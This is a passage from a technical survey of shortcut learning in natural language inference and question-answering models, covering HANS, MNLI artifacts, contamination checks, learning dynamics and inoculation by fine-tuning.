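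Preferences for one answer also distort results in newer models. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI pairs, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of them. They corrected for this by subtracting from each answer's score its average over all the items:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y} \big( s_y(x) - \bar{s}_y \big)$$

Here $s_y(x)$ is the score for answer $y$ on item $x$, and $\bar{s}_y$ is its average. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction.

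Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models use shortcuts more when they answer without reasoning. For Llama 2 with three examples, accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs fell from 75.3% to 48.5% and then to 3.6% as model size increased. But the smallest model scored only 40.2% on MNLI, so its higher HANS accuracy doesn't show understanding. When the prompt contained only the request, however, the largest Llama 2 did best of the three on subsequences and constituents. Step-by-step reasoning helped in most cases, though it made GPT-4 worse on subsequences.

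Adding a tautology such as "and green is not red" lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI from 85.6% to 54.3%. Irrelevant text may explain part of the drop, as in the tests by Naik and colleagues, because repeated tautologies without a negation lowered accuracy to 67.4%. But GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often, which is evidence of a negation heuristic.

### Tests that the model may have read

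We can conclude little from a high score on HANS, such as GPT-4's 100% on overlap, if the test may have been in the model's pretraining data. HANS uses only thirty templates, so a model pretrained on it could have learned the templates' answers without remembering any particular pair. A low score is more informative, because exposure to the answers should only have raised it.

MNLI is older and more widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked whether memorization could explain why models keep much of their score on it after the nouns are deleted. If it does, deletion should reduce accuracy less on items from the pretraining data than on other items. If shortcuts explain it, the items that models still get right should be the ones that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve.

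A search of the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open language model, looked for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. It found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and more than 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Yet with nouns removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance score on MNLI and only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The hypotheses rarely appeared in the data, so the ANLI matches mostly reflect that dataset's use of Wikipedia passages.

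Comparing individual items gave the same result. Of 80 comparisons between found and unfound premises, only seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

Another of their checks shows how easily a contamination test can mislead. They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. On two-sentence tasks, the model was right 43% to 70% of the time, which could be mistaken for memorization, but most of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence. When the hidden word did not appear there, the model was right only 23% to 35% of the time.

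The new pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built from recent text give stronger evidence than either check, because no model can have memorised them. They dropped any premise that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's data, and fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. On the pairs in MNLI's style, removing nouns lowered models' scores less when a classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses could solve the pair. The gap was 11 to 28 points, and it was reliable for seven of the eight models. This pattern can come from cues in the hypotheses but not from memory of test items.

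The new items do not show where the models learned the cues. A model pretrained on MNLI's training pairs could have learned from them that "never" goes with contradiction and applied this to new pairs, so contamination can cause a shortcut as well as hide one. The items are also easy, partly because the researchers kept only those whose human labels matched the intended ones. They test cues in the hypothesis, not the heuristics that HANS tests. A fresh version of HANS would need new sentence patterns, because a model that had seen the old templates would keep its advantage if only the nouns changed.

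### Word overlap inside newer models

Overlap still affects how newer models represent sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, built sets of three sentences: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$ in different words, and a distractor $w$ that shares most of the original's words but changes its meaning. At each layer of a model, they measured the distance $\delta$ between the sentences' vectors and counted how often the original and the paraphrase were the closest pair:

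$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(a,p,w) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\delta(a,p) < \min\{\delta(a,w),\, \delta(p,w)\}\big]$$

If the three distances in each triple were randomly ordered, the rate would be one third. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, vectors grouped sentences by shared words in every layer, though less so in the last layers. Training models to follow instructions improved the later layers but did not remove the effect.

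Models trained specifically to produce vectors that reflect meaning did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. The relation changes resemble the swapped subjects and objects in HANS. But Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between vectors, and a model that does poorly on that measure may still answer correctly when asked about the same two sentences. The result applies more directly to search systems and other tools that compare texts by their vectors.

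### Filling gaps in a text from memory

A heuristic similar to the attestation heuristic appears in text annotation, where researchers use language models to record what a document says about a person. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested for it by putting each of 995 public figures' names in short texts about an ordinary person. Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous namesake, for instance by describing a plumber in Winnipeg, and others left out occupation, age and country. Wang and Song told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it didn't contain the answer. Identical texts with invented names served as controls.

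GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 93% to 99% of the famous people, but none of them replaced a stated fact with a remembered one in the standard test. When the text did not state a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always declined to give it, while Luna often gave the answer it remembered. For example, when the only text was "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", Luna gave her occupation as entertainment. The table shows how much more often Luna did this for famous names than for invented ones, in percentage points.

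| Instructions | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Warning that annotators with low accuracy lose their place | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for any answer except "cannot determine" | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder that the person may only share a famous name | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under the standard instructions, Luna supplied 359 labels for famous names, and 354 of them were true of the celebrity, so checking the labels against an encyclopedia would have missed the problem almost entirely. Hiding the names also reduced the effect to zero. The reminder made Luna less accurate at recording gender when the text did state it.

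A text that doesn't address the answer is the closest match to the random premises that McKenna and colleagues used, since neither kind of text supports or contradicts the answer. Two of the three newer models passed the test with such texts, although the tasks differ and Wang and Song explicitly offered the option to abstain. Famous names did affect Gemini's ratings in a looser judgement. On job applications with little detail, it rated applicants with celebrities' names 0.28 points higher for leadership on a ten-point scale.

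Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from 1,519 biomedical yes/no questions, and the language models they tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using medical knowledge from memory. This is useful to someone who wants a correct answer, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of reading.

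### Which results carry over to current models

The evidence is uneven across generations of models. A dash marks a heuristic that these studies did not test in newer models.

| Heuristic | Models tested up to 2024 | Models tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Following a trigger in the prompt's examples | GPT-2 and OPT did | – |
| Answering entailment because the hypothesis is a known fact | LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM did | One of three filled silent texts from memory, and none overrode a stated fact |
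| Answering entailment because the premise is rarer | LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM did | – |
| Ignoring what the request says | GPT-3 and T0 largely did | One added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate or cut it to zero |
| Judging entailment by word overlap | Llama 2 did, and GPT-4 mostly did not | Overlap shapes the vectors of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Using cues in the hypothesis, such as negation | GPT-4 probably did | All eight models benefited from such cues, though none depended on them |

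The evidence that current models exploit artifacts is strongest for cues in the hypothesis, because it comes from new test items and many models. For word overlap, newer models' answers seem better than their vectors. Alavi's HANS result for the prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests this, provided the model had not already seen the test.

Reasoning before answering might weaken these heuristics. Of the eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, Grok 4.7 always reasons first. With nouns removed, it kept 43% of its above-chance score on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap between the two tasks than for the models that answered directly. These figures are based on raw accuracy on 400 items per task. On the new MNLI-style pairs, Grok still lost 22.7 points less on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others.

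## Finding when in fine-tuning a heuristic is learned

To find out when a model learns a heuristic, researchers save copies of it at intervals during fine-tuning, or fine-tune separate copies on larger and larger subsets of the data. They then score each copy separately on examples that follow the artifact and examples that contradict it. A model that is learning the heuristic improves only on the examples that follow the artifact, while a model that is learning the task improves on both.

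### Learning curves for a planted cue

In real data, the examples that contradict an artifact may also be harder for other reasons. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoided this problem by adding an artificial cue. They attached a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs, using 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these pairs, depending on the run. They tested BERT throughout training on two versions of the same test pairs, one with the digit always right and one with it always wrong.

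Early in training, accuracy reached 100% on examples where the digit was right and fell to almost 0% where it was wrong. This pattern was clearest when the digit was right in 90% of examples. It appeared within the first 10,000 training steps, which Utama and colleagues describe as a small fraction of the data. But with batches of 32, 10,000 steps would cover about four fifths of MNLI, so training on small subsets gives better evidence of how little data a model needs to learn the heuristic.

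Utama and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of BERT for three passes, each on 2,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, about 0.5% of the training set. They split the development set into easy and hard pairs, as Gururangan and colleagues did, once with a simple model that used only word overlap and once with a simple model that used only the hypothesis.

| Simple model used for the split | BERT on easy pairs | BERT on hard pairs |
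|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

One run failed to learn anything. In all the others, overall accuracy was 61% to 65% and the gaps were more than 20 points, so BERT favours both kinds of artifact after seeing very little data. But a model that followed only the overlap or hypothesis rule would get every hard pair wrong, and these models got about half of them right. BERT therefore did not rely on the real artifacts as completely as it did on the digit. Utama and colleagues had also searched for a subset size and number of passes that produced a confident early model with 60% to 70% accuracy, to use as the biased model in a debiasing method. After a single pass through 5,000 pairs, BERT gave most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4.

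### What changes after the MNLI score levels off

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs (full passes through the training data), but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the 100 BERT models they compared for three epochs, so the models' scores on HANS were probably still improving when training stopped.

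Tu and colleagues also tracked the MNLI pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. On the development set, accuracy on such pairs levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs.

A rough calculation shows why such pairs come last. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailments in MNLI's training set whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, or 0.19% of the data. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, perhaps because they matched words more strictly.) Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on each of them, for a loss of 2.3. Together they add only

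$$\frac{727}{392{,}702} \times 2.3 \approx 0.004$$

to the average loss. At the start of training, when a model that guesses has a loss of about 1.1, this is less than half a percent of the total. Once the loss on all other pairs has fallen to 0.01, it is about 30%, and further training has a much stronger reason to fix them.

The final scores fit this explanation, since longer training helped most where MNLI had the most counterexamples. After training for up to 20 epochs, BERT scored 75.8% on HANS's overlap pairs, 59.1% on its constituent pairs and 52.7% on its subsequence pairs. The heuristic gives the correct answer in half of these pairs. If BERT got nearly all of those right, it solved about 52% of the misleading overlap pairs, 18% of the misleading constituent pairs and 5% of the misleading subsequence pairs. Of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% contradict the overlap heuristic,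 which leaves about 110 for the other two.

Tu and colleagues tested the role of contradicting examples more directly by removing them. They deleted non-entailments from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest overlap. Once the cut reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS, but deleting as many random examples did not have this effect. The researchers also trained BERT on QQP, a set of paired Quora questions, together with related datasets, and it scored 45.9% on the part of PAWS built from Quora questions. Deleting 228 contradicting pairs from QQP's 364,000 lowered the score to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

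### Parts of the model that appear early

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether the late rise on HANS happens because the model drops the heuristic and switches to a better rule. They took a fine-tuned BERT that showed the same late rise and searched for small sets of attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that could reproduce its answers without the rest. With 70% of the components switched off, BERT still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed nearly all the misleading HANS pairs.

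All twelve searches at this level, and all twelve with 50% switched off, kept the same nine heads. These heads were also in the copy saved just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. Four of the nine heads connect words that occur in both sentences, which a model must do to measure overlap. As accuracy on HANS rose, the number of components needed to match it grew sharply, while the number needed to match accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same.

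Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT learns to handle the exceptions by adding heads that build on the early ones. Switching off the early heads in the full model sharply reduced its accuracy on HANS, so deleting the parts that compute a heuristic is unlikely to fix the problem. The evidence that the nine heads carry out the heuristic is weaker, because it comes largely from which words they attend to.

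### Probing BERT as the training set grows

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, can show what information the vectors contain even if the model's answers do not reflect it. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on MNLI subsets of five sizes, containing only entailments and contradictions, and trained two kinds of probe at each size. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on the correct labels. The unsupervised probe uses no labels. It receives each sentence pair twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a direction in the vectors along which the two versions get opposite truth values.

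The table gives their accuracy at layer 23 of 24, averaged over five runs. Chance is 50%.

| Training examples | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 59% | 61% | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% | 70% | 51% |
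| 16,000 | 86% | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| 8,000 from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% | 84% | 65% |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux use the gap between MNLI and HANS to measure reliance on the syntactic heuristics. The supervised probe shows no gap up to 1,000 examples and a gap of about 15 points at 8,000. This fits the finding that 2,000 examples are enough for the smaller BERT to favour overlap.

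They conclude that reliance grows with the amount of training data, but the gap is no wider at 16,000 examples than at 8,000. The fall in the HANS score at 8,000 examples is unexplained, and it is smaller at layer 24. Every model made five passes through its data, so the model trained on 16,000 examples took about 10,000 steps and the model trained on 25 took about 20. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training steps.

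In the model trained on 16,000 examples, the supervised probe's accuracy on MNLI rose from 61% at layer 19 to 84% at layer 21. On HANS it was still 57% at layer 21 and reached 72% only at layer 23. The heuristics seem to take shape in the last five layers, though the probe may also do worse on HANS because the HANS sentences differ from those the model was tuned on.

BERT's own answers on HANS stayed at chance, while the supervised probe reached 72%. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux take this as a sign that BERT has information about these pairs that it doesn't use, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected. But a supervised probe may learn part of the distinction itself rather than find it in BERT, and the unsupervised probe found almost nothing.

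### Why the shortcut comes first

One reason is coverage, since a rule that fits most of the training examples lowers the average loss most. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, add a second factor, which is how easily the model can read each feature. They compare a target feature $t$, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature $s$, which usually accompanies it:

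$$\text{relative ease of } t = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

Minimum description length (MDL) is roughly the number of bits needed to convey a feature's values to someone who has the model's representation. It is small for features that a classifier learns quickly. If the shortcut's MDL divided by the target's MDL is above 1, the target is easier to read from the representation than the shortcut.

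They first trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, while the rule that determined the label varied.

| Rule that sets the label | MDL of the shortcut (thousand bits) | MDL of the rule (thousand bits) | Relative ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
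| Its first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the rule was to look for a 1, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training sequences contained a 2 without the target feature. When the rule was to compare the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the 2 even when such counterexamples were a large part of the data.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of their 20 datasets, the verb in every grammatical sentence follows a singular noun, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", although the verb's subject is "teachers". They started from 2,000 sentences and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model's F1 score exceeded 0.99. This share was smaller when the target feature was easier to read, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT,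 −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to read than the shortcut, models learned it even if the two always occurred together in training.

The measure predicts behaviour better than it explains it, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. They computed MDL by training the whole model to separate two groups of examples. For the target feature in the grammar datasets, these were sentences that follow the shortcut and sentences that contradict it. The model has to separate the same two groups in fine-tuning, so some correlation between MDL and its behaviour is to be expected.

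How easy a feature is to extract can also change after pretraining. In a similar artificial task, Joshi and colleagues found that an irrelevant shortcut was harder to extract from the trained network when its correlation with the label was weaker, while a feature that the label depends on stayed easy to extract.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained by reward and finds that this training also favors features that are easier to extract. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that the idea is harder to apply to a model that learns from examples in its prompt.

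### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations based on coverage, ease and the scarcity of contradicting examples are mostly compatible. In each, a model first learns whatever lowers the loss quickly and needs counterexamples to move beyond it. They differ in what should happen when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

Neither coverage nor ease alone explains how much a model relies on a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues found that two shortcuts with the same share of counterexamples can mislead a model to different degrees. In Utama and colleagues' four settings, the planted digit was equally easy to read, yet BERT relied on it more when it was right more often.

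Tu and colleagues' results on PAWS suggest that the contradicting examples also vary in difficulty. Models trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy, but models trained on PAWS struggled to reach 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS.

Lovering and colleagues suggest first training a model on a task such as parsing, to make the target feature easier to extract, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. It is unclear whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the training data matters, since both rose together in the grammar datasets. Adding ordinary examples while keeping the same counterexamples would separate the two.

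### Early stopping, small datasets and longer training

Developers often stop training when the score on ordinary development data stops improving. For BERT on MNLI, this happens around epoch 3, before most of the improvement on HANS. Stopping when the development loss rises is no safer, because Tu and colleagues saw this loss increase while accuracy stayed flat. They recommend new criteria for choosing a model. One option is to track accuracy on development pairs that contradict a known artifact, such as high-overlap non-entailments, which keeps HANS unused until the final test.

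A small training set makes the problem worse because it contains hardly any counterexamples. If 727 of MNLI's 392,702 pairs completely contradict the overlap heuristic, a random sample of 2,000 contains about four. However, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux found no sign of the heuristics in BERT fine-tuned on only 25 or 100 examples, though it had barely learned the task either.

Longer training helps only if the data contain counterexamples that the model can learn from. Tu and colleagues' BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, up from 53.8% in earlier work with shorter training, but on PAWS it scored only 36.1%, up from 33.5%. More data of the same kind may not help. *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer across NLP Tasks* (2019) trained a BERT on MNLI and then on SNLI. After the SNLI training, its accuracy fell from 8.9% to 2.9% and from 25.2% to 9.4% on two of the three kinds of misleading HANS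 pair, and rose from 53.4% to 55.2% on the third, though these scores varied a lot between runs.

A model can also learn a shortcut late in fine-tuning. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP with less weight on the examples that were easy for an early model, then gradually restored the weight. When they restored it completely by the end of training, the gain on PAWS from the lower weight disappeared.

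## Adding counterexamples to tell a gap in the data from a limit of the model

Removing the MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic makes pretrained models worse on HANS, so adding more such pairs might make them better. Adding them also helps diagnose why a model fails a challenge set. The model may be unable to draw the inference, or the heuristic may never have been penalised in training, and a low score alone does not show which.

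### Inoculation and its three outcomes

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a test that, like a vaccine, exposes a model to a small dose of the data it fails on. The researcher trains a model on the original dataset and scores it on the original test set and the challenge set. The researcher then continues training on a few challenge examples that are in neither test set, until accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes, and scores the model on both test sets again.

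Suppose a model scores 85% on its original test set and 45% on a challenge set, and we then train it on 200 challenge examples. The table gives three possible results, with invented scores. The share of the gap closed is the gain on the challenge set divided by the original 40-point gap.

| Result | Original test | Challenge set | Gap closed | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
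| The gap closes | 84% | 81% | 90% | The training data lacked such examples | Add varied examples and test on new sentence patterns |
| Little changes | 85% | 47% | 5% | The model cannot learn this from 200 examples | Try more examples, then another model |
| The original score falls | 72% | 83% | 95% | The two datasets conflict | Look for label skews and cues in both datasets |

A developer who looked only at the challenge set would choose the model that scores 83%, even though it lost 13 points on the original task. Real results can fall between these three cases.

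### Stress tests, distractors and tables

Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to ESIM and DAM, both trained on MNLI, using up to 1,000 examples from each of five stress tests by Naik and colleagues. On the tests that append "and true is true" or "and false is not true", ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap while keeping its accuracy on MNLI. Liu and colleagues reasonably attribute these failures to gaps in MNLI, but ESIM may have learned to handle only these two phrases. Naik and colleagues retrained a model on "false is not true", and it seems to have learned to handle only that phrase.

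Neither model closed much of the gap on misspelled words or very long premises, and accuracy on MNLI did not fall. One possible reason ESIM failed on misspellings is that it treats each word as a unit, but a version that also took the letters as input did no better. The result for long premises means less, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on them.

An unchanged score could also mean that the added examples were too few or too uninformative. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) argues that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Standard neural models failed even on artificial inference datasets that provably meet this condition. Only models designed for the task, which combine the premise and hypothesis jointly, did well, and even they made mistakes. Failure on such datasets is better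 evidence of a limit of the model than failure after adding 1,000 examples.

On Naik and colleagues' test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DAM with 750, but both became substantially less accurate on MNLI. It is unlikely that a model learns arithmetic from so few sentences. Liu and colleagues found that three rules correctly label 6,233 of the test's 7,596 examples, or 82%:

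- if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction;
- if the hypothesis contains one of them, answer neutral;
- if only the premise does, answer entailment.

The challenge set had artifacts of its own, and a model that learned them would do worse on ordinary pairs. Another of the stress tests has the same problem in its labels. Every example is a contradiction, so a model could get them all right by always giving that answer.

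The result was similar for question answering. After further training on 400 examples with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model trained on SQuAD, closed more than 60% of its performance gap on such examples, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned to ignore the end of the passage, where the distractor always appears.

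Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, applied inoculation to inference from tables. The premise is a Wikipedia infobox, such as one listing an album's release date and length, and the hypothesis is a sentence about it. They edited hypotheses so that the correct label flipped, then trained RoBERTa on 100 edited examples. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on flipped hypotheses from the test set but fell from 74.9% to 67.4% on the ordinary test set. Using 200 or 300 examples gave almost the same results as using 100.

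Gupta and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa relies on artifacts in the original data that do not work in the edited data, and vice versa. But much of the fall in accuracy may have come from leaving the neutral label out of the edited examples. Accuracy on original entailments and contradictions fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, so most of the loss was probably on neutral examples, which the added data did not train RoBERTa to recognise. This does not explain their second experiment, in which they changed facts in the tables instead and accuracy on original entailments and contradictions fell by about six points.

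Accuracy on the original test can also fall because of poor training settings. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) therefore introduces "lossless inoculation", which selects the settings with the highest average accuracy on the original and challenge data. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) uses the same rule.

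### Retraining with HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues added many more examples. They generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's thirty templates, none identical to a pair in HANS, and mixed them into MNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. They then trained each model again from the start. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
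|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

The results for BERT and ESIM suggest a gap in MNLI. DAM is limited by the model itself, which ignores word order. It could still reach 100% on the constituent pairs because a single word such as "unless", "or" or "probably" identifies the misleading ones.

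These scores would also be high if the models had memorised the thirty templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each leaving six templates out of the added data and testing the models on those six. The table shows some of the results for BERT, with invented example sentences that follow the templates.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | MNLI only | MNLI plus other templates |
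|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge saw the actor | The actor saw the judge | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Probably the judge saw the actor | The judge saw the actor | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Certainly the judge saw the actor | The judge saw the actor | entailment | 100% | 96% |
| Unless the judge slept, the actor ran | The judge slept | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Because the judge slept, the actor ran | The judge slept | entailment | 100% | 3% |
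| The judge was seen by the actor | The judge saw the actor | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The judge was seen by the actor | The actor saw the judge | entailment | 100% | 0% |

The results for "probably" and "certainly" are the best evidence of transfer. The added data contained neither template, yet BERT separated them well, so it must have used what it had already learned about the two words. The 100% for "unless" is weaker evidence, despite being higher, because BERT also rejected nearly all the clauses after "because". This suggests that it had learned to reject any clause in that position.

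On passive sentences, a new heuristic seems to have replaced the old one. Trained on MNLI alone, BERT accepted every entailed passive. When McCoy and colleagues left entailed passives out of the added data, the added passives that remained were all non-entailments, and BERT and the three other models then scored 0% on the entailed ones. They suggest that BERT had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. In the opposite experiment, the only passives in the added data were entailed, and BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. It had also scored 0% on them before the data was added, so the old overlap heuristic explains this result equally well.

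### A few hundred swapped sentences

Retraining on the test's own templates cannot show whether BERT already had the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes two possibilities. If BERT knows the grammar but did not learn from MNLI that it matters for inference, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve its performance on that construction and others. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it should need many examples of each construction.

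They used a program to swap the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became a premise, paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which it does not entail. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and trained BERT 15 times with each amount. The program sometimes produced odd sentences and wrong labels, but accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

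| HANS pairs | Correct answer | No pairs added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other overlap pairs | non-entailment | 30% | 44% | 64% | 66% |
| Other overlap pairs | entailment | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence pairs | non-entailment | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence pairs | entailment | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
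| Constituent pairs | non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent pairs | entailment | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Adding about 400 examples, or 0.1% of MNLI, was enough for BERT to handle swaps perfectly. Accuracy also improved on other constructions. For example, on misleading pairs with relative clauses, it rose from 33% to 83% with the largest set of added examples. Shuffling the words of MNLI pairs and giving them random labels did not help, so the improvement did not come just from showing BERT that overlap is unreliable.

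Some of the improvement comes only from BERT rejecting hypotheses more often. With the largest set, average accuracy across entailment and non-entailment rises from 63% to about 72% for the other overlap pairs, so BERT got better at telling entailment from non-entailment there. The average rises only from 52% to 54% for subsequences and from 56% to about 58% for constituents.

BERT got worse overall on passives. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 13% on misleading pairs but fell from 100% to 67% on entailed ones. Adding passive sentences to the training data did not help either, since BERT trained on the largest set of them still got only 1% of the misleading passives right. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT's pretraining may not represent passives well enough for a small amount of added data to work. BERT can learn them, though, because it scored 100% after McCoy and colleagues' retraining,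 which included about 1,000 examples of each template.

### Learning the phenomenon or learning the test

A model that improves after inoculation may have learned the phenomenon, or only the way the challenge set presents it. In the invented example, the model that rose to 81% might still score about 45% on the same kind of inference in new sentence patterns. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, therefore varied the training and test examples separately. They used two kinds of inference, one in which "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him" and one in which "3 apples" entails "more than 2 apples".

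They wrote templates from MNLI premises and had crowd workers fill in the gaps, so they could control sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and the range of the numbers. BERT struggled to extend the cake inference to sentences of different complexity, and needed training on a relatively large variety of complex ones. It failed to generalise the number inference from one range of numbers to another. Ordinary inoculation, which draws the training and test examples from the same source, might have missed this.

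McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a dataset that other researchers had built from comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. Training on the HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on misleading short pairs from 28% to 73%, but on misleading long pairs only from 26% to 33%. They attribute the difference to most HANS sentences being short, which would mean that part of what BERT learned depended on sentence length.

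Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested Liu and colleagues' suspicion about the distractor sentences. They trained a small model called ELECTRA on SQuAD and inoculated it with examples from Adversarial SQuAD, which adds one distractor to the end of each passage. They shuffled the sentences of each passage so the distractor could be anywhere, and also tested the model on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. One version of the training used examples they call ambiguous, meaning those on which the model's F1 score varied most over five training passes.

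| Examples added | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled passages | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

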